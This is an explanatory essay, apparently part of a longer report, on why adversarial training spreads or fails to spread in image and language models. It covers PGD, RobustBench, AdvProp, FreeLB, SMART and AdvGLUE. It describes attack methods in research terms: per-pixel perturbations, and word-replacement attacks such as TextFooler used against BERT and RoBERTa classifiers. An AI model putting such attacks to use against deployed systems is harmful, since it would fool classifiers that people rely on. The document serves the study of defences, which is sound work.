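Adversarial training is the most widely studied defence against adversarial examples, and it usually makes an image classifier less accurate on ordinary images. The hypothesis predicts that specialists will study it but few others will use it, and the evidence on image models fits this fairly well. But the method also multiplies the compute needed for training, which could explain the pattern even if leaderboards had no effect. AdvProp, a variant that raises accuracy but still takes a lot of compute, gives some idea of which explanation matters more.

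### Training on the worst version of each image

Ordinary training adjusts a network's weights, the numbers that determine its answers, to reduce the average loss on the training images. Adversarial training reduces the loss on the worst version of each image that an attacker could make within a set limit. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote this as a min-max problem:

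min_θ average_(x,y) [ max_δ L(θ, x + δ, y) ], with |δ_i| ≤ ε for every pixel i

Here x is an image, y is its correct label, θ stands for the weights and L is the loss. δ is the attacker's change to the image, and ε is the most that any pixel may change. The inner part is a search for the change that raises the loss most, and the outer part is a search for weights that keep the loss low despite that change.

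Solving the inner part exactly is impractical for a large network, so researchers approximate it with projected gradient descent (PGD):

1. Add a small random change to the image.
2. Work out, for each pixel, whether a higher or lower value would increase the loss.
3. Move every pixel a small step in that direction.
4. Pull back any pixel that has gone past the limit. This is the projection.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a fixed number of times, then update the weights on the altered image as in ordinary training.

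Suppose the limit is 8 on the usual brightness scale of 0 to 255, and each step is 2. A pixel that was originally 120 can end up anywhere from 112 to 128. If the random start puts it at 125 and brightening it increases the loss, it moves to 127 and then to 129, which the projection cuts back to 128.

Each repetition requires another forward and backward pass through the network. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, calculate that with the ten repetitions now common on CIFAR-10, each training iteration takes nine times as much computation as an ordinary one.

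Mądry and colleagues used seven repetitions and a limit of 8 on CIFAR-10. Their network's clean accuracy (on unaltered images) was 95.2% with ordinary training and 87.3% with adversarial training. The adversarially trained network's robust accuracy was 45.8% against the strongest attack they tried. On handwritten digits, an easier task, clean accuracy fell only from 99.2% to 98.8%, and robust accuracy was at least 89.3% in all their tests.

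Adversarial training also failed in two ways. A CIFAR-10 network trained on a one-step attack, which takes little compute, learned to resist that attack but had no resistance to PGD. Some small networks trained on strong attacks learned nothing useful and gave the same answer for every image.

### How RobustBench exposed weak defences

Robust accuracy is hard to measure because a stronger attack may succeed where a weaker one failed. If an attack fools a model on 48 of 100 images, the model's robust accuracy is at most 52%, but a better attack might fool it on 90. Researchers who tested their own defences with weak attacks therefore reported figures that were far too high.

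Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues set up a public leaderboard, *RobustBench* (2020), to deal with this. They test every model with AutoAttack, a suite of four attacks run in turn, each on the images the model still classifies correctly after the earlier attacks. AutoAttack needs no tuning, so a defence can't look good because someone chose poor attack settings. They run the test themselves, and they exclude some types of defence that tend to obstruct standard attacks without making the model much more robust. If anyone finds an attack that lowers a model's accuracy further than AutoAttack does, the leaderboard records the lower score.

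Some of the corrections were large. One defence published at ICLR in 2020 had a reported robust accuracy of 52.4%. AutoAttack reduced this to 18.5%, and a more persistent version of one of its attacks reduced it to 7.4%. On RobustBench's CIFAR-10 leaderboard, four other defences have a robust accuracy below 1.5%, including two from papers at leading conferences. The network that Mądry and colleagues trained scores 44.0%, close to their own figure.

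AutoAttack can also overestimate robustness. A method called MeanSparse scores 75.3% against AutoAttack, which would rank it first, but attacks adapted to the method lower its score to 73.1%, which ranks it second. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) uses the AutoAttack score and calls MeanSparse the most robust model.

RobustBench gave specialists a headline metric of their own, but its effect on the pace of progress is unclear. The best robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 had already risen from 44.0% to 65.9% by October 2020, when Croce and colleagues published their first version. It reached 73.7% by 2024, and Bunzel found no newer entries in July 2026. Progress may simply have become harder. RobustBench's effect on testing is clearer. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) still uses CIFAR-10, the limit of 8 and AutoAttack, which it describes as widely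 considered the most reliable test. It also reports a modest loss of clean accuracy, which it calls a common trade-off.

### Can a model be both accurate and robust?

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) proved in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* that, for some tasks, no change to the training method can make a model robust without lowering its accuracy.

"Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy" describes an invented task in which a model sorts inputs into two classes, A and B. One feature of each input points to the right class 95% of the time and is sturdy, meaning that a small change cannot reverse it. Many other features are each only weakly related to the class, but together they give the right answer more than 99% of the time. By shifting each weak feature slightly, an attacker can make them all look typical of the other class.

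Suppose a model has 99% clean accuracy. The sturdy feature is wrong for 5% of inputs, so the model must get at least four fifths of these right, which means following the weak features instead. An attacker can take an input from class A, leave the sturdy feature alone and shift the weak ones towards B. The result looks just like an unaltered B whose sturdy feature happens to be wrong, and the model labels at least four fifths of such inputs B. Its robust accuracy is therefore at most 0.95 × 0.2 = 19%. The general bound is

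robust accuracy ≤ p / (1 − p) × clean error rate

where p is how often the sturdy feature is right. With 96% clean accuracy, robust accuracy could be as high as 76%. A model that uses only the sturdy feature gets 95% on both. More training data would not remove the conflict, because it is part of the task.

Two replies question how far the proof applies to photographs. *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* (2018) disputes that the altered inputs are proper adversarial examples. In the case it examines, the sturdy feature already pointed to the wrong class before the attack. Afterward every feature does, so no classifier could be expected to give the original label. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) argues that in standard image datasets, pictures from different classes are far enough apart for a classifier to be both accurate and robust. It concludes that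 the trade-off is "not intrinsic" to image classification, which would mean that current training methods cause it.

Neither reply shows a flaw in the mathematics, and Tsipras and colleagues claimed only that such a conflict may exist in real data. The practical question for adoption is how much the available methods lower accuracy.

### How far more data narrows the gap

A more hopeful reply is that robust models need more data. RobustBench lists three versions of the same architecture, WideResNet-70-16, on CIFAR-10:

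| Additional training images | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None (2020) | 85.3% | 57.1% |
| Images from outside CIFAR-10 (2020) | 91.1% | 65.9% |
| 50 million synthetic images (2023) | 93.3% | 70.7% |

The two 2020 versions are a good comparison because they come from the same paper, and both kinds of accuracy improved a lot. The 2023 version also differs in other ways. The current leader, a larger network by Bartoldson and colleagues, used 300 million synthetic images and has 93.7% clean and 73.7% robust accuracy. An ordinary network on the same leaderboard has 94.8% clean and 0% robust accuracy. The loss of clean accuracy relative to that network has shrunk from 7.6 points for Mądry and colleagues' model to 1.1 for the leader.

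That comparison favors the leader, which is much bigger than the ordinary network and was trained on far more data. The best ordinary CIFAR-10 model in Bunzel's comparison reaches 99.5%, nearly 6 points higher. Tsipras and colleagues found that giving both models more data can widen the gap. In their experiments, adversarial training sometimes raised clean accuracy when there were few training images, especially on handwritten digits, but lowered it with the full datasets.

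Bunzel compared the robust models on RobustBench with ordinary models. These are the average losses where an ordinary accuracy was available for exactly the same architecture:

| Dataset and limit | Robust models | Average loss of clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 41 | 7.9 points |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | 10 | 14.0 points |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | 30 | 8.5 points |

For other models, Bunzel used a similar architecture as a stand-in. At least one CIFAR-100 model seems to have a CIFAR-10 score as its baseline, so the comparisons with exactly matching architectures are more reliable. The ImageNet baselines come mostly from older training recipes. TorchVision's newer recipe raised ResNet-50's accuracy by nearly 5 points, so choosing a robust model over the best ordinary download could lose more accuracy than the table shows.

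The average clean accuracy of robust ImageNet models rose from 62.6% for those published in 2019 to 77.4% for those published in 2024. But 29 of the 30 models used no additional data, so the idea that more data will close the accuracy gap has barely been tested on ImageNet. One reason, according to *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (2024), is that the repeated attacks take so much computing power that the method is hard to scale up.

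Even on CIFAR-10, more data and computing power may not be enough. Bartoldson and colleagues trained models of different sizes on different amounts of synthetic data, and they predict from the results that robust accuracy will level off near 90%, about the level they estimate for people. Reaching that level with current methods would take roughly 10³⁰ calculations, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 high-end chips. This is a long extrapolation from models that used around 10²¹ calculations at most, but it suggests that improving the methods will help more than adding computing power.

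### What the fixed limits leave out

RobustBench's main rankings let an attacker change every pixel by up to 8/255 of the brightness range on the CIFAR datasets, and 4/255 on ImageNet. Another CIFAR-10 ranking limits the total size of the change. Fixed limits make scores comparable, but they exclude many attacks, such as rotating an image, changing its colours or covering part of it with a printed patch. The scores also provide little information about robustness to larger changes. Mądry and colleagues' digit classifier resisted attacks well up to the limit used in its training, but its accuracy fell sharply just beyond that limit.

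A limit can also be too loose for some images. Bartoldson and colleagues showed people a small sample of attacked pictures that had fooled their best model, and estimated that about 10% of all attacked images no longer fit their original label. People no longer saw a horse in one altered picture of a horse. The benchmark counts a model as wrong on such images if it agrees with people, so a perfect score is not a sensible goal.

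Croce and colleagues acknowledge that a good result does not guarantee safety in real use. They also found that robustness can worsen two other safety properties, calibration and the ability to recognise unfamiliar images. Models trained to resist per-pixel changes had an average expected calibration error of 21%, compared with 4% for an ordinary model, mostly because they were underconfident. Temperature scaling removed much of the difference. The per-pixel models were also generally worse at recognising unfamiliar images, though models trained with a limit on total change did about as well as ordinary ones.

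Ranking by robust accuracy also undervalues clean accuracy, the reverse of the original problem. MixedNUTS, which combines an ordinary classifier with a robust one, has 95.2% clean and 69.7% robust accuracy. It is 1.5 points more accurate than the leader on ordinary images and 4 points less accurate under attack. It ranks sixth, although many users would probably prefer it to the leader because most of their images will be ordinary.

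### AdvProp, a version that raises accuracy

Xie, Tan and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Improve Image Recognition*, instead used adversarial examples to try to improve accuracy on ordinary images. They suspected that earlier attempts had failed because of batch normalisation, a common step in image networks that rescales internal signals using the average and spread of the current batch of images. Adversarial images produce different averages from ordinary ones, so a single set of statistics suits neither.

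Their method, AdvProp, trains on both kinds of image but keeps separate statistics for each. All the other weights are shared. After training, the developer discards the statistics for altered images, so the finished model is no larger or slower than usual. Xie and colleagues, most of whom worked at Google, compared it with ordinary training and with adversarial training that lacked the separate statistics:

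| Model | Ordinary training | Adversarial training | AdvProp |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 76.7% | 73.5% | 77.1% |
| ResNet-200 | 79.3% | 77.9% | 80.1% |
| EfficientNet-B7 | 84.5% | 85.1% | 85.2% |

On ResNet-50, the separate statistics turned a 3.2-point loss of accuracy into a 0.4-point gain. On the large EfficientNet-B7, adversarial training raised accuracy even without separate statistics. Xie and colleagues attribute this to the stronger network and to a weaker attack than earlier researchers had used. Adversarial training therefore commonly, but not always, lowers accuracy, and *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021) treats AdvProp as an exception.

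A still larger network, EfficientNet-B8, reached 85.5% with AdvProp, then the best ImageNet result without extra data. AdvProp also made models more reliable on naturally difficult pictures and on images with blur, noise and similar damage. EfficientNet-B7's accuracy on the difficult pictures rose from 37.7% to 44.7%. Xie and colleagues had turned a defence into a way of raising the headline metric, but they did not report accuracy under attack, so the paper doesn't show how much protection the models still had.

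Google released models trained with AdvProp in its official EfficientNet repository, but AdvProp did not become a standard part of training. PyTorch's twelve-step recipe of 2021 omitted AdvProp but included label smoothing, which added 0.3 points, slightly less than AdvProp's gain on the same architecture.

The extra computing time is the most likely reason. Label smoothing adds almost none, while AdvProp, in the setting that gave EfficientNet-B7 its 85.2%, runs five attack steps for every batch of images. *Fast AdvProp* (2022) reports that when AdvProp was limited to an ordinary amount of training computation, it could make only 15 passes through the data and its accuracy dropped to 66.8%. AdvProp's gains were also small compared with those from other methods. According to Bunzel's figures, the best ImageNet accuracy rose from 87.5% in 2019 to 90.2% in 2020, helped by very large collections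 of extra images. AdvProp also relies on batch normalisation, which vision transformers generally don't use.

This counts against the simplest form of the hypothesis, in which any method spreads if it raises the score. A ranking by accuracy doesn't account for training costs, but the competing teams have budgets and will choose the cheapest way to gain a point. If cost limited the adoption of a version that raised accuracy, it probably also limited the adoption of the version that lowers it.

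### Who uses adversarial training

Among specialists, adversarial training has been a clear success. Croce and colleagues counted more than 3,000 papers on adversarial examples, and the best entries on their leaderboard were still variants of Mądry and colleagues' method. Anyone can use the leaderboard's software to download a robust model with two lines of code, but only five of the original 80-plus models were ImageNet models trained to resist per-pixel attacks.

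Standard pretrained vision models seem to do without adversarial training. PyTorch's recipe has no adversarial step, and Bunzel uses TorchVision's standard ImageNet models as examples of ordinary training. *Robustness Tokens* (2025) names several methods developers use to train popular vision models such as DINOv2 and CLIP, including filling in hidden parts of an image and learning which items belong together, but adversarial training is not among them. It also notes that practitioners increasingly start from these public models instead of training their own, so whatever the original developers leave out will be missing unless somebody adds it later.

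Adversarial training can be added after pretraining, and for a small task it takes little compute. *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* (2026) estimates that 40 passes of adversarial training on CIFAR-10, starting from a pretrained vision transformer, would take just under five hours on one consumer graphics card. Faster methods have also existed for years. One from 2020 has 43.2% robust accuracy on RobustBench, almost the same as Mądry and colleagues' model, but its clean accuracy is about 4 points lower. The compute required is therefore a good explanation for why developers leave adversarial training out of large pretraining runs, but a weaker one for why users don't add it to small models.

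Bunzel argues that a company might accept a 2-point loss of accuracy from adversarial training as insurance against attacks, but find a model unusable if it loses 10 points. Most papers on robustness, Bunzel adds, don't give the figure needed to tell how large the loss would be. These papers compare new robust models with older robust models, so they don't show how much accuracy an ordinary user would lose.

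There is little public evidence on whether companies use adversarial training in their products. They have a reason to keep their defences secret, and some may use it in face recognition or content filtering without announcing it. If most do not, the loss of accuracy could be reason enough, even without a leaderboard. It is also doubtful that many real attackers alter pixels in the way this training defends against. The language tasks where adversarial training raises accuracy help to distinguish these explanations.

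## What happened to adversarial training in language, where it can raise accuracy?

Between 2019 and 2021, several language models at the top of the GLUE and SuperGLUE leaderboards used adversarial training, which generally raised their scores. This fits the prediction that a safety method spreads when it improves the headline metric. But the developers altered the numbers that represent words inside a model, not the words themselves. The resulting models were not reliably harder to fool by changing words, and in one experiment the method made a model slightly easier to fool.

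### Why researchers altered embeddings instead of words

An attacker can brighten a pixel from 120 to 122 and still have a valid image. Words can't be changed by such small amounts. An attacker can replace whole words, but has to search for replacements that fool the model. Altinisik, Sajjad and colleagues (2022) note in *Impact of Adversarial Training on Robustness and Generalizability of Language Models* that a sentence of m words with n possible replacements for each has (n + 1)^m versions, which is nearly 10 million for ten words with four replacements each. A replacement can also change the sentence's meaning and make the original label wrong.

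Miyato, Dai and Goodfellow (2016), in *Adversarial Training Methods for Semi-Supervised Text Classification*, avoided the search by altering embeddings, the lists of numbers a model uses to represent words. These numbers can change by any amount, so the methods from image research work on them. One version reduced a film-review classifier's error rate from 7.39% to 5.91%, matching the best published result.

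Miyato and colleagues also gave up the original purpose of adversarial training. They described their method as "no longer intended as a defense against an adversary" because an altered embedding doesn't correspond to any real word and an attacker usually can't reach a model's embeddings. They used it only for regularisation, which means keeping a model from fitting its training examples so closely that it does worse on new ones.

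### How FreeLB works

Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2019), in *FreeLB*, applied the idea to BERT and its successor RoBERTa. Developers first train such models on large amounts of general text (pre-training), then train them briefly on a particular task (fine-tuning). FreeLB changes only the fine-tuning. It approximates the same min-max problem as adversarial training for images, but the attacker changes embeddings instead of pixels. For each batch of sentences, the program does the following:

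1. Add a small random change to the word embeddings.
2. Run the model forwards and backwards to find how the loss depends on each weight and on each number in the embeddings.
3. Add the result for the weights to a running average, and use the result for the embeddings to take the next PGD step, within a limit on the total change.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the model has seen K altered versions, then update the weights once, using the average.

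Suppose a word's embedding has only two numbers, 0.50 and −0.20, and the loss rises fastest in the direction (0.6, 0.8). A step of length 0.1 in that direction moves the embedding to 0.56 and −0.12. The label stays the same, because Zhu and colleagues assume such a small change does not affect the meaning.

Ordinary PGD training uses the repeated steps only to find a bad change, and then updates the weights on the final version. But the backward pass in step 2 also provides the information for updating the weights at almost no extra cost. FreeLB uses this information from every repetition, so the weights reduce the average loss over all K versions:

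(1/K) × Σ_t L(θ, x + δ_t, y), for t = 0 to K − 1

Here x stands for the original embeddings and δ_t for the change after t steps. This is the "free" part of the name, though the whole method, with three versions, takes about three times as much computation as ordinary fine-tuning.

### Gains on GLUE and SuperGLUE

FreeLB raised the GLUE score of BERT-base, the smaller standard version of BERT, from 78.3 to 79.4. It raised RoBERTa-large's score from 88.5 to 88.8, using an ensemble of seven models for each task. The second gain was small, but it set a new state of the art in September 2019.

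A few months later, Jiang, He and colleagues (2019), in *SMART*, went further. SMART keeps the ordinary training loss and adds a penalty based on how much a small change to the embeddings can alter the model's output:

total loss = ordinary loss + λ × (largest change in output within the limit)

The number λ sets the weight of the penalty. SMART also penalizes large changes to the model's predictions in any single update. In December 2019 a SMART model scored 89.9 on GLUE, just above the 89.7 of Google's T5, which had about 30 times as many parameters.

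Adversarial training was only one reason for that score. The entry also used multi-task learning (training one model on several tasks together), extra training data and, for some tasks, ensembles. A single RoBERTa model with SMART scored 88.4. Jiang and colleagues separated the effects in a smaller experiment on BERT-base. The adversarial penalty produced most of SMART's gain on MNLI, a large dataset about whether one sentence follows from another. Accuracy there rose from 84.5% to 85.6% with the full method, but only to 84.8% without the penalty. The penalty added little on RTE, a similar but much smaller dataset, where accuracy rose from 63.5% to 71.2% with it and to 70.8% without it.

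The Microsoft model that led SuperGLUE in January 2021 was an ensemble of versions of DeBERTa. He, Liu and colleagues (2020) fine-tuned the largest version with SiFT, an adversarial training method related to SMART. Embeddings vary more in size in larger models, which makes adversarial training unstable, so SiFT rescales them before altering them. Even a single model scored 89.9, just above the human score of 89.8. Their paper, *DeBERTa*, reports that the rescaling helped substantially but gives no score for the same model without SiFT. With a margin of only 0.1 points, we can't tell whether the single model would have passed the human score without adversarial training.

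### Adversarial pre-training

ALUM, from Liu, Cheng and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Training for Large Neural Language Models*, moves the method into pre-training, when BERT learns to fill in missing words. They trained BERT-base normally for 500,000 steps and then adversarially for another 500,000. An adversarial step took about 1.5 times as long as an ordinary one. To separate the effect of the method from that of extra training, they also trained an ordinary BERT for about the same total time:

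| Test | BERT | BERT, trained longer | ALUM |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI (accuracy) | 84.5% | 85.0% | 85.8% |
| SQuAD 1.1, questions about a passage (F1) | 88.5 | 89.6 | 90.8 |
| Adversarial SQuAD, with a misleading sentence added (F1) | 54.0 | 56.2 | 60.4 |
| ANLI, sentences that people wrote to fool models (accuracy) | 47.4% | 47.8% | 50.1% |

On SQuAD, nearly half of ALUM's gain over ordinary BERT could have come from longer training. The rest is good evidence that altering embeddings can improve both accuracy and the handling of misleading text. But Adversarial SQuAD and ANLI are fixed sets of hard examples, so they don't show how well a model resists someone who keeps trying new wordings until one works.

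Adoption of adversarial training among leading teams was narrower than these results suggest. FreeLB, SMART, ALUM and DeBERTa all came wholly or partly from Microsoft, while T5 and Google's ALBERT, which scored 89.4 on GLUE, did not use it. Even at Microsoft, DeBERTa's four authors, who had all worked on ALUM, did not use adversarial pre-training for DeBERTa. Pre-training the large version (smaller than the one with SiFT) took 20 days on 96 graphics chips even without it, so the extra computation is a plausible reason, as it was for AdvProp in vision.

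### Were the models harder to fool?

Liu and colleagues cite an attack that reduced BERT's accuracy on Yelp reviews from 95.6% to 6.8%, so there was plenty of room to improve robustness. Zhu and colleagues tested FreeLB's robustness only to changes in embeddings, not to rewritten sentences. On one grammar dataset, a small change raised the loss of an ordinary RoBERTa by 0.00061 and the loss of the FreeLB version by only 0.00014, which shows that the training worked as intended.

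Altinisik and colleagues tested this directly. They fine-tuned a small BERT to judge whether film reviews were favourable, using two datasets: IMDB, which has long reviews, and MR, which has short ones. They compared ordinary fine-tuning with seven other methods, including these:

- PGD training on embeddings, with three steps per batch. It is close to FreeLB but lacks some of its refinements.
- A2T-MLM, which attacks the model during training by replacing words with alternatives that another language model suggests, and then trains on the altered reviews.
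- Back-translation, which translates reviews into another language and back before training, and adds the resulting paraphrases to the training data. It does not look for a worst case.

They then attacked each model with four programs that replace words. Attack success is the share of reviews on which an attack fooled the model, averaged over the four programs, so lower is better:

| Method | IMDB accuracy | IMDB attack success | MR accuracy | MR attack success |
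|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 93.49% | 63.8% | 85.27% | 62.0% |
| PGD on embeddings | 93.80% | 66.2% | 86.59% | 60.5% |
| A2T-MLM (word replacement) | 92.70% | 49.2% | 83.90% | 57.2% |
| Back-translation | 93.44% | 41.6% | 84.96% | 56.5% |

On IMDB, PGD training on embeddings produced the most accurate model, but attacks succeeded against it slightly more often than against ordinary BERT. Training on text with replaced words reduced attack success by 14.6 points and accuracy by 0.8 points. So for language, as for images, the training that protected against realistic attacks made the model less accurate.

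The results on MR are less clear. Embedding training reduced attack success there by 1.5 points and raised accuracy by 1.3 points. Word replacement still protected more than embedding training, but by only 3.3 points, compared with 17 on IMDB.

The averages also hide large differences between attacks. On IMDB, embedding training reduced the A2T attack's success rate from 59.5% to 43.0% but increased TextFooler's from 80.6% to 94.7%. A2T chooses which word to replace by checking how strongly the loss depends on each embedding, the same information that embedding training uses. TextFooler instead deletes words one at a time to see which matter most. This difference may explain why the training helped only against A2T, though Altinisik and colleagues did not test this.

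A more general reason is that replacing a word moves its embedding all the way to that of another word, which is probably much further than the tiny changes made in training. Altinisik and colleagues say that the relation between changes to embeddings and changes to words needs more research. They also point out that they tested only a small BERT, though they expect the comparison between the methods to hold for larger models. Their main tests cover only one kind of task.

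### A broader test with human checks

Automatic attacks can also change what a sentence means. If an attack turns a favourable review into a lukewarm one, a model that changes its answer may be right. In *Adversarial GLUE*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021) tried to remove such cases from their benchmark, AdvGLUE. They applied 14 kinds of attack to five GLUE tasks. They kept an automatically altered example only if it fooled several versions of BERT and RoBERTa and at least four of five people still gave the original answer.

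The filtering removed around 90% of the automatic attacks. In their detailed results, Wang and colleagues report that 60–80% of the examples were dropped before human review, because they didn't fool the other models or changed too many words. People then rejected a large share of the rest. In their summary, however, Wang and colleagues attribute the removals to changed meanings and confused annotators. Attack success rates measured without such filtering, including those in the film-review experiment, may make models look easier to fool than they are.

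The scores on ordinary GLUE questions and on AdvGLUE were:

| Model | GLUE | AdvGLUE |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 85.8 | 33.7 |
| BERT with SMART | 85.7 | 30.3 |
| RoBERTa | 91.4 | 50.2 |
| RoBERTa with FreeLB | 92.3 | 50.5 |
| RoBERTa with SMART | 92.6 | 53.7 |
| DeBERTa (large, not the SuperGLUE version) | 92.7 | 60.9 |
| ELECTRA | 93.2 | 41.7 |

SMART improved RoBERTa's score by 3.5 points but lowered BERT's by 3.4. FreeLB's gain of only 0.3 points combines large changes in both directions. It raised RoBERTa's accuracy from 45.4% to 62.2% on RTE but lowered it from 50.8% to 31.6% on the main MNLI test. FreeLB also did worse than plain RoBERTa on four of the five kinds of word-level attack, whereas SMART did better on all five. Embedding training can therefore help against changed words, but not reliably. Wang and colleagues call the improvements from existing methods "incremental".

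Choosing a better pre-trained model made more difference than either method, since DeBERTa scored 7 points higher than RoBERTa with SMART. But a high GLUE score did not guarantee robustness. ELECTRA had the highest in the comparison and did worse on AdvGLUE than plain RoBERTa. These comparisons are also complicated because Wang and colleagues kept automatic attacks that had fooled BERT and RoBERTa. This makes the test especially hard for those two models, and a modified RoBERTa may gain a little just by being different.

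### Cost as a rival explanation

Speed may be another reason to prefer embeddings. Altinisik and colleagues found that fine-tuning on IMDB took 79 minutes with the ordinary method, 158 minutes with PGD on embeddings and 1,494 minutes, or about 25 hours, with A2T-MLM, which replaces words. Someone who had never seen a leaderboard might choose embeddings over word replacement for that reason alone. Word replacement also did worse on unfamiliar text, which users would have good reason to care about. After training on MR, the A2T-MLM model classified 81.8% of Yelp reviews correctly, compared with 87.1% for ordinary BERT and 88.2% for embedding training.

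Back-translation helps to separate computing time from accuracy. On IMDB, it took 210 minutes, left accuracy almost unchanged and protected the model better than any of the adversarial methods. It probably works especially well there because long reviews produce more varied paraphrases. A team that wanted protection could therefore have had some without a day of computing or a large loss of accuracy. But this comparison appeared in 2022, after the race on GLUE was over, so the teams that competed in 2019 couldn't have known about it.

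The researchers' stated aims are clearer evidence. Zhu and colleagues say they set aside the security benefits of adversarial training to study how it affects performance on new data. Jiang and colleagues present SMART mainly as a way to reduce overfitting. Near the end of their paper, they test its robustness on ANLI, where it raised RoBERTa's accuracy by 7.4 points. In both papers, a technique from security research became a way to get better scores, as the hypothesis predicts, though most users also want better performance on new data.

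### After GLUE

Researchers soon found that the adversarial part might be unnecessary. In *Better Fine-Tuning by Reducing Representational Collapse*, Aghajanyan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2020) replaced SMART's search for the worst change with random noise. Their method, R3F, matched or exceeded SMART and FreeLB on many GLUE tasks. Compared with ordinary fine-tuning, by their count, R3F takes a third more computation, and SMART and FreeLB take at least twice as much. In 2016, every adversarial method that Miyato and colleagues tried had done better than random noise, but they used an older type of network and different tasks.

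The search for the worst change is the part of these methods that imitates an attacker. Once random noise gave similar scores with less computation, anyone who used the methods only for accuracy had little reason to keep the search. In 2022, *Representation Projection Invariance Mitigates Representation Collapse* used R3F as a baseline and left out FreeLB and SMART because R3F had outperformed them. *Improving Pre-trained Language Model Fine-tuning with Noise Stability Regularization* (2022) also chose random noise, arguing that it takes less computation and is closer to the errors in real data. It also argued that robustness to natural noise conflicts with robustness to attacks.

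*NEFTune* (Jain, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) later applied noise to chatbots, adding it to the embeddings while training Meta's LLaMA-2-7B to follow instructions. The model's score on AlpacaEval, a benchmark that compares chatbots' answers, rose from 29.79% to 64.69%. NEFTune is directly linked to FreeLB through Tom Goldstein, who worked on both, but it doesn't use an adversary.

Adversarial fine-tuning was still in use in 2022, when *A Novel DeBERTa-based Model for Financial Question Answering Task* used SiFT and called it a "trick" for improving training. Nobody appears to have counted how many released or deployed language models use such methods. DeBERTa's download numbers would not provide that count, because He and colleagues applied SiFT only when they fine-tuned the largest version for SuperGLUE. Anyone who downloads a pre-trained DeBERTa has to add the adversarial step themselves.

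## Could something other than leaderboards explain the pattern?

A developer may leave out a safety method for reasons that have nothing to do with rankings. The method may take too much computing power, or guard against attacks that nobody makes. The team may lack the tools and skills, its customers may not care, or it may expect larger models to solve the problem anyway. These explanations differ in what they predict:

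| Explanation | Developers should skip | Developers should still use |
|---|---|---|
| Computing cost | adversarial training | temperature scaling and simple OOD detectors |
| Unrealistic attacks | adversarial training against tiny changes | calibration, OOD detection and defences against common attacks |
| Missing tools and skills | any method outside the standard libraries | any method, if the team includes experts |
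| Little demand | methods that customers don't ask for | methods that prevent losses customers notice |
| Faith in larger models | any method that scale might make unnecessary | methods for failures that persist in larger models |

### Computing cost

The computation that adversarial training requires explains much about its adoption, probably including why AdvProp, the version that raises accuracy, did not become standard. But it can't explain the adoption of the other two methods, because temperature scaling and basic OOD detection take almost no computation. If computation were the main obstacle, released models would usually come with a fitted temperature, but most of those that researchers have tested don't seem to.

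### Do real attackers make tiny changes?

Adversarial training for images protects against an attacker who changes each pixel very slightly. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, argued that papers on such defences mostly studied "toy games" unrelated to any specific security concern. One of their realistic examples is someone who illegally streams a pay-per-view boxing match and must get past an automatic copyright filter. The picture must stay watchable, but it doesn't have to look like the original, because the viewers want the attack to succeed. Pirates crop the picture or film a television screen, and a defence against tiny pixel changes isn't designed to stop either. Gilmer and colleagues exempt some work on spam, malware and network intrusion from their criticism.

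In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023) looked for attackers who use the methods in research papers. They found no incident involving adversarial examples or gradients in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported failures. (A gradient shows how the loss would change with each part of the input, and PGD uses it to choose its steps.) They also studied data from a security company that uses deep learning to detect phishing websites. In July 2022, the detector was unsure about some 9,000 pages, which experts had to check by hand. The vast majority were unlike anything in the training data. In a small sample of the rest, the attackers had used decades-old tricks.

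This case also matters for the other two safety methods. The company's deployed system passed uncertain inputs to people, presumably to avoid costly mistakes rather than to climb a ranking. Most of the uncertain pages were unfamiliar ones, so the realistic threat is a reason to use OOD detection.

Practitioners report few attacks on models. *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2022) surveyed 139 people who work with machine learning. About 17% said they had seen someone get around their AI systems, but only five described an attack on the model itself. Two cases involved corrupted training data. Two were image recognition errors in autonomous vehicles, which the respondents doubted anyone had caused on purpose. The fifth was the only fairly clear case of deliberate evasion, in which users spammed a recruitment system to improve their job search. Many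 other descriptions were too vague to classify.

Low counts are weak evidence of safety, however, because few people look for attacks. Mink, Kaur and colleagues (2023) interviewed 21 data scientists and engineers for *Security is not my field, I’m a stats guy*, and none of them monitored their models for attacks. Some real attacks are known, including one in which criminals got past the face recognition of Ant Group, a Chinese financial company, to impersonate victims. In presenting their work, Apruzzese and colleagues answered "We cannot prove it (yet)" to the question of whether real attackers compute gradients.

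A larger survey suggests that the threat is real but exaggerated. In *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023) asked 271 practitioners about access to their models and data. All six of the most studied kinds of attack, including adversarial examples, were relevant in practice, but researchers often assumed that attackers have more access than they do. Some attacks, for instance, require more queries than an outsider could realistically send, although others need only a few. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) goes further, claiming that most defences for systems that detect network intrusions take a lot of resources and achieve little, though it uses this claim to promote its own approach.

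Apruzzese and colleagues conclude that security teams have given these defences low priority because real attackers use simple tactics. This reasonably explains why companies skip adversarial training on images. It doesn't explain why leading GLUE teams used adversarial training on embeddings, since they did so to improve performance, not security.

Leaderboards may have helped keep unrealistic attacks popular among specialists, since a fixed limit on how much each pixel can change makes scores easy to compare. But Gilmer and colleagues criticized specialists' reliance on such attacks two years before RobustBench existed.

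### Missing tools and skills

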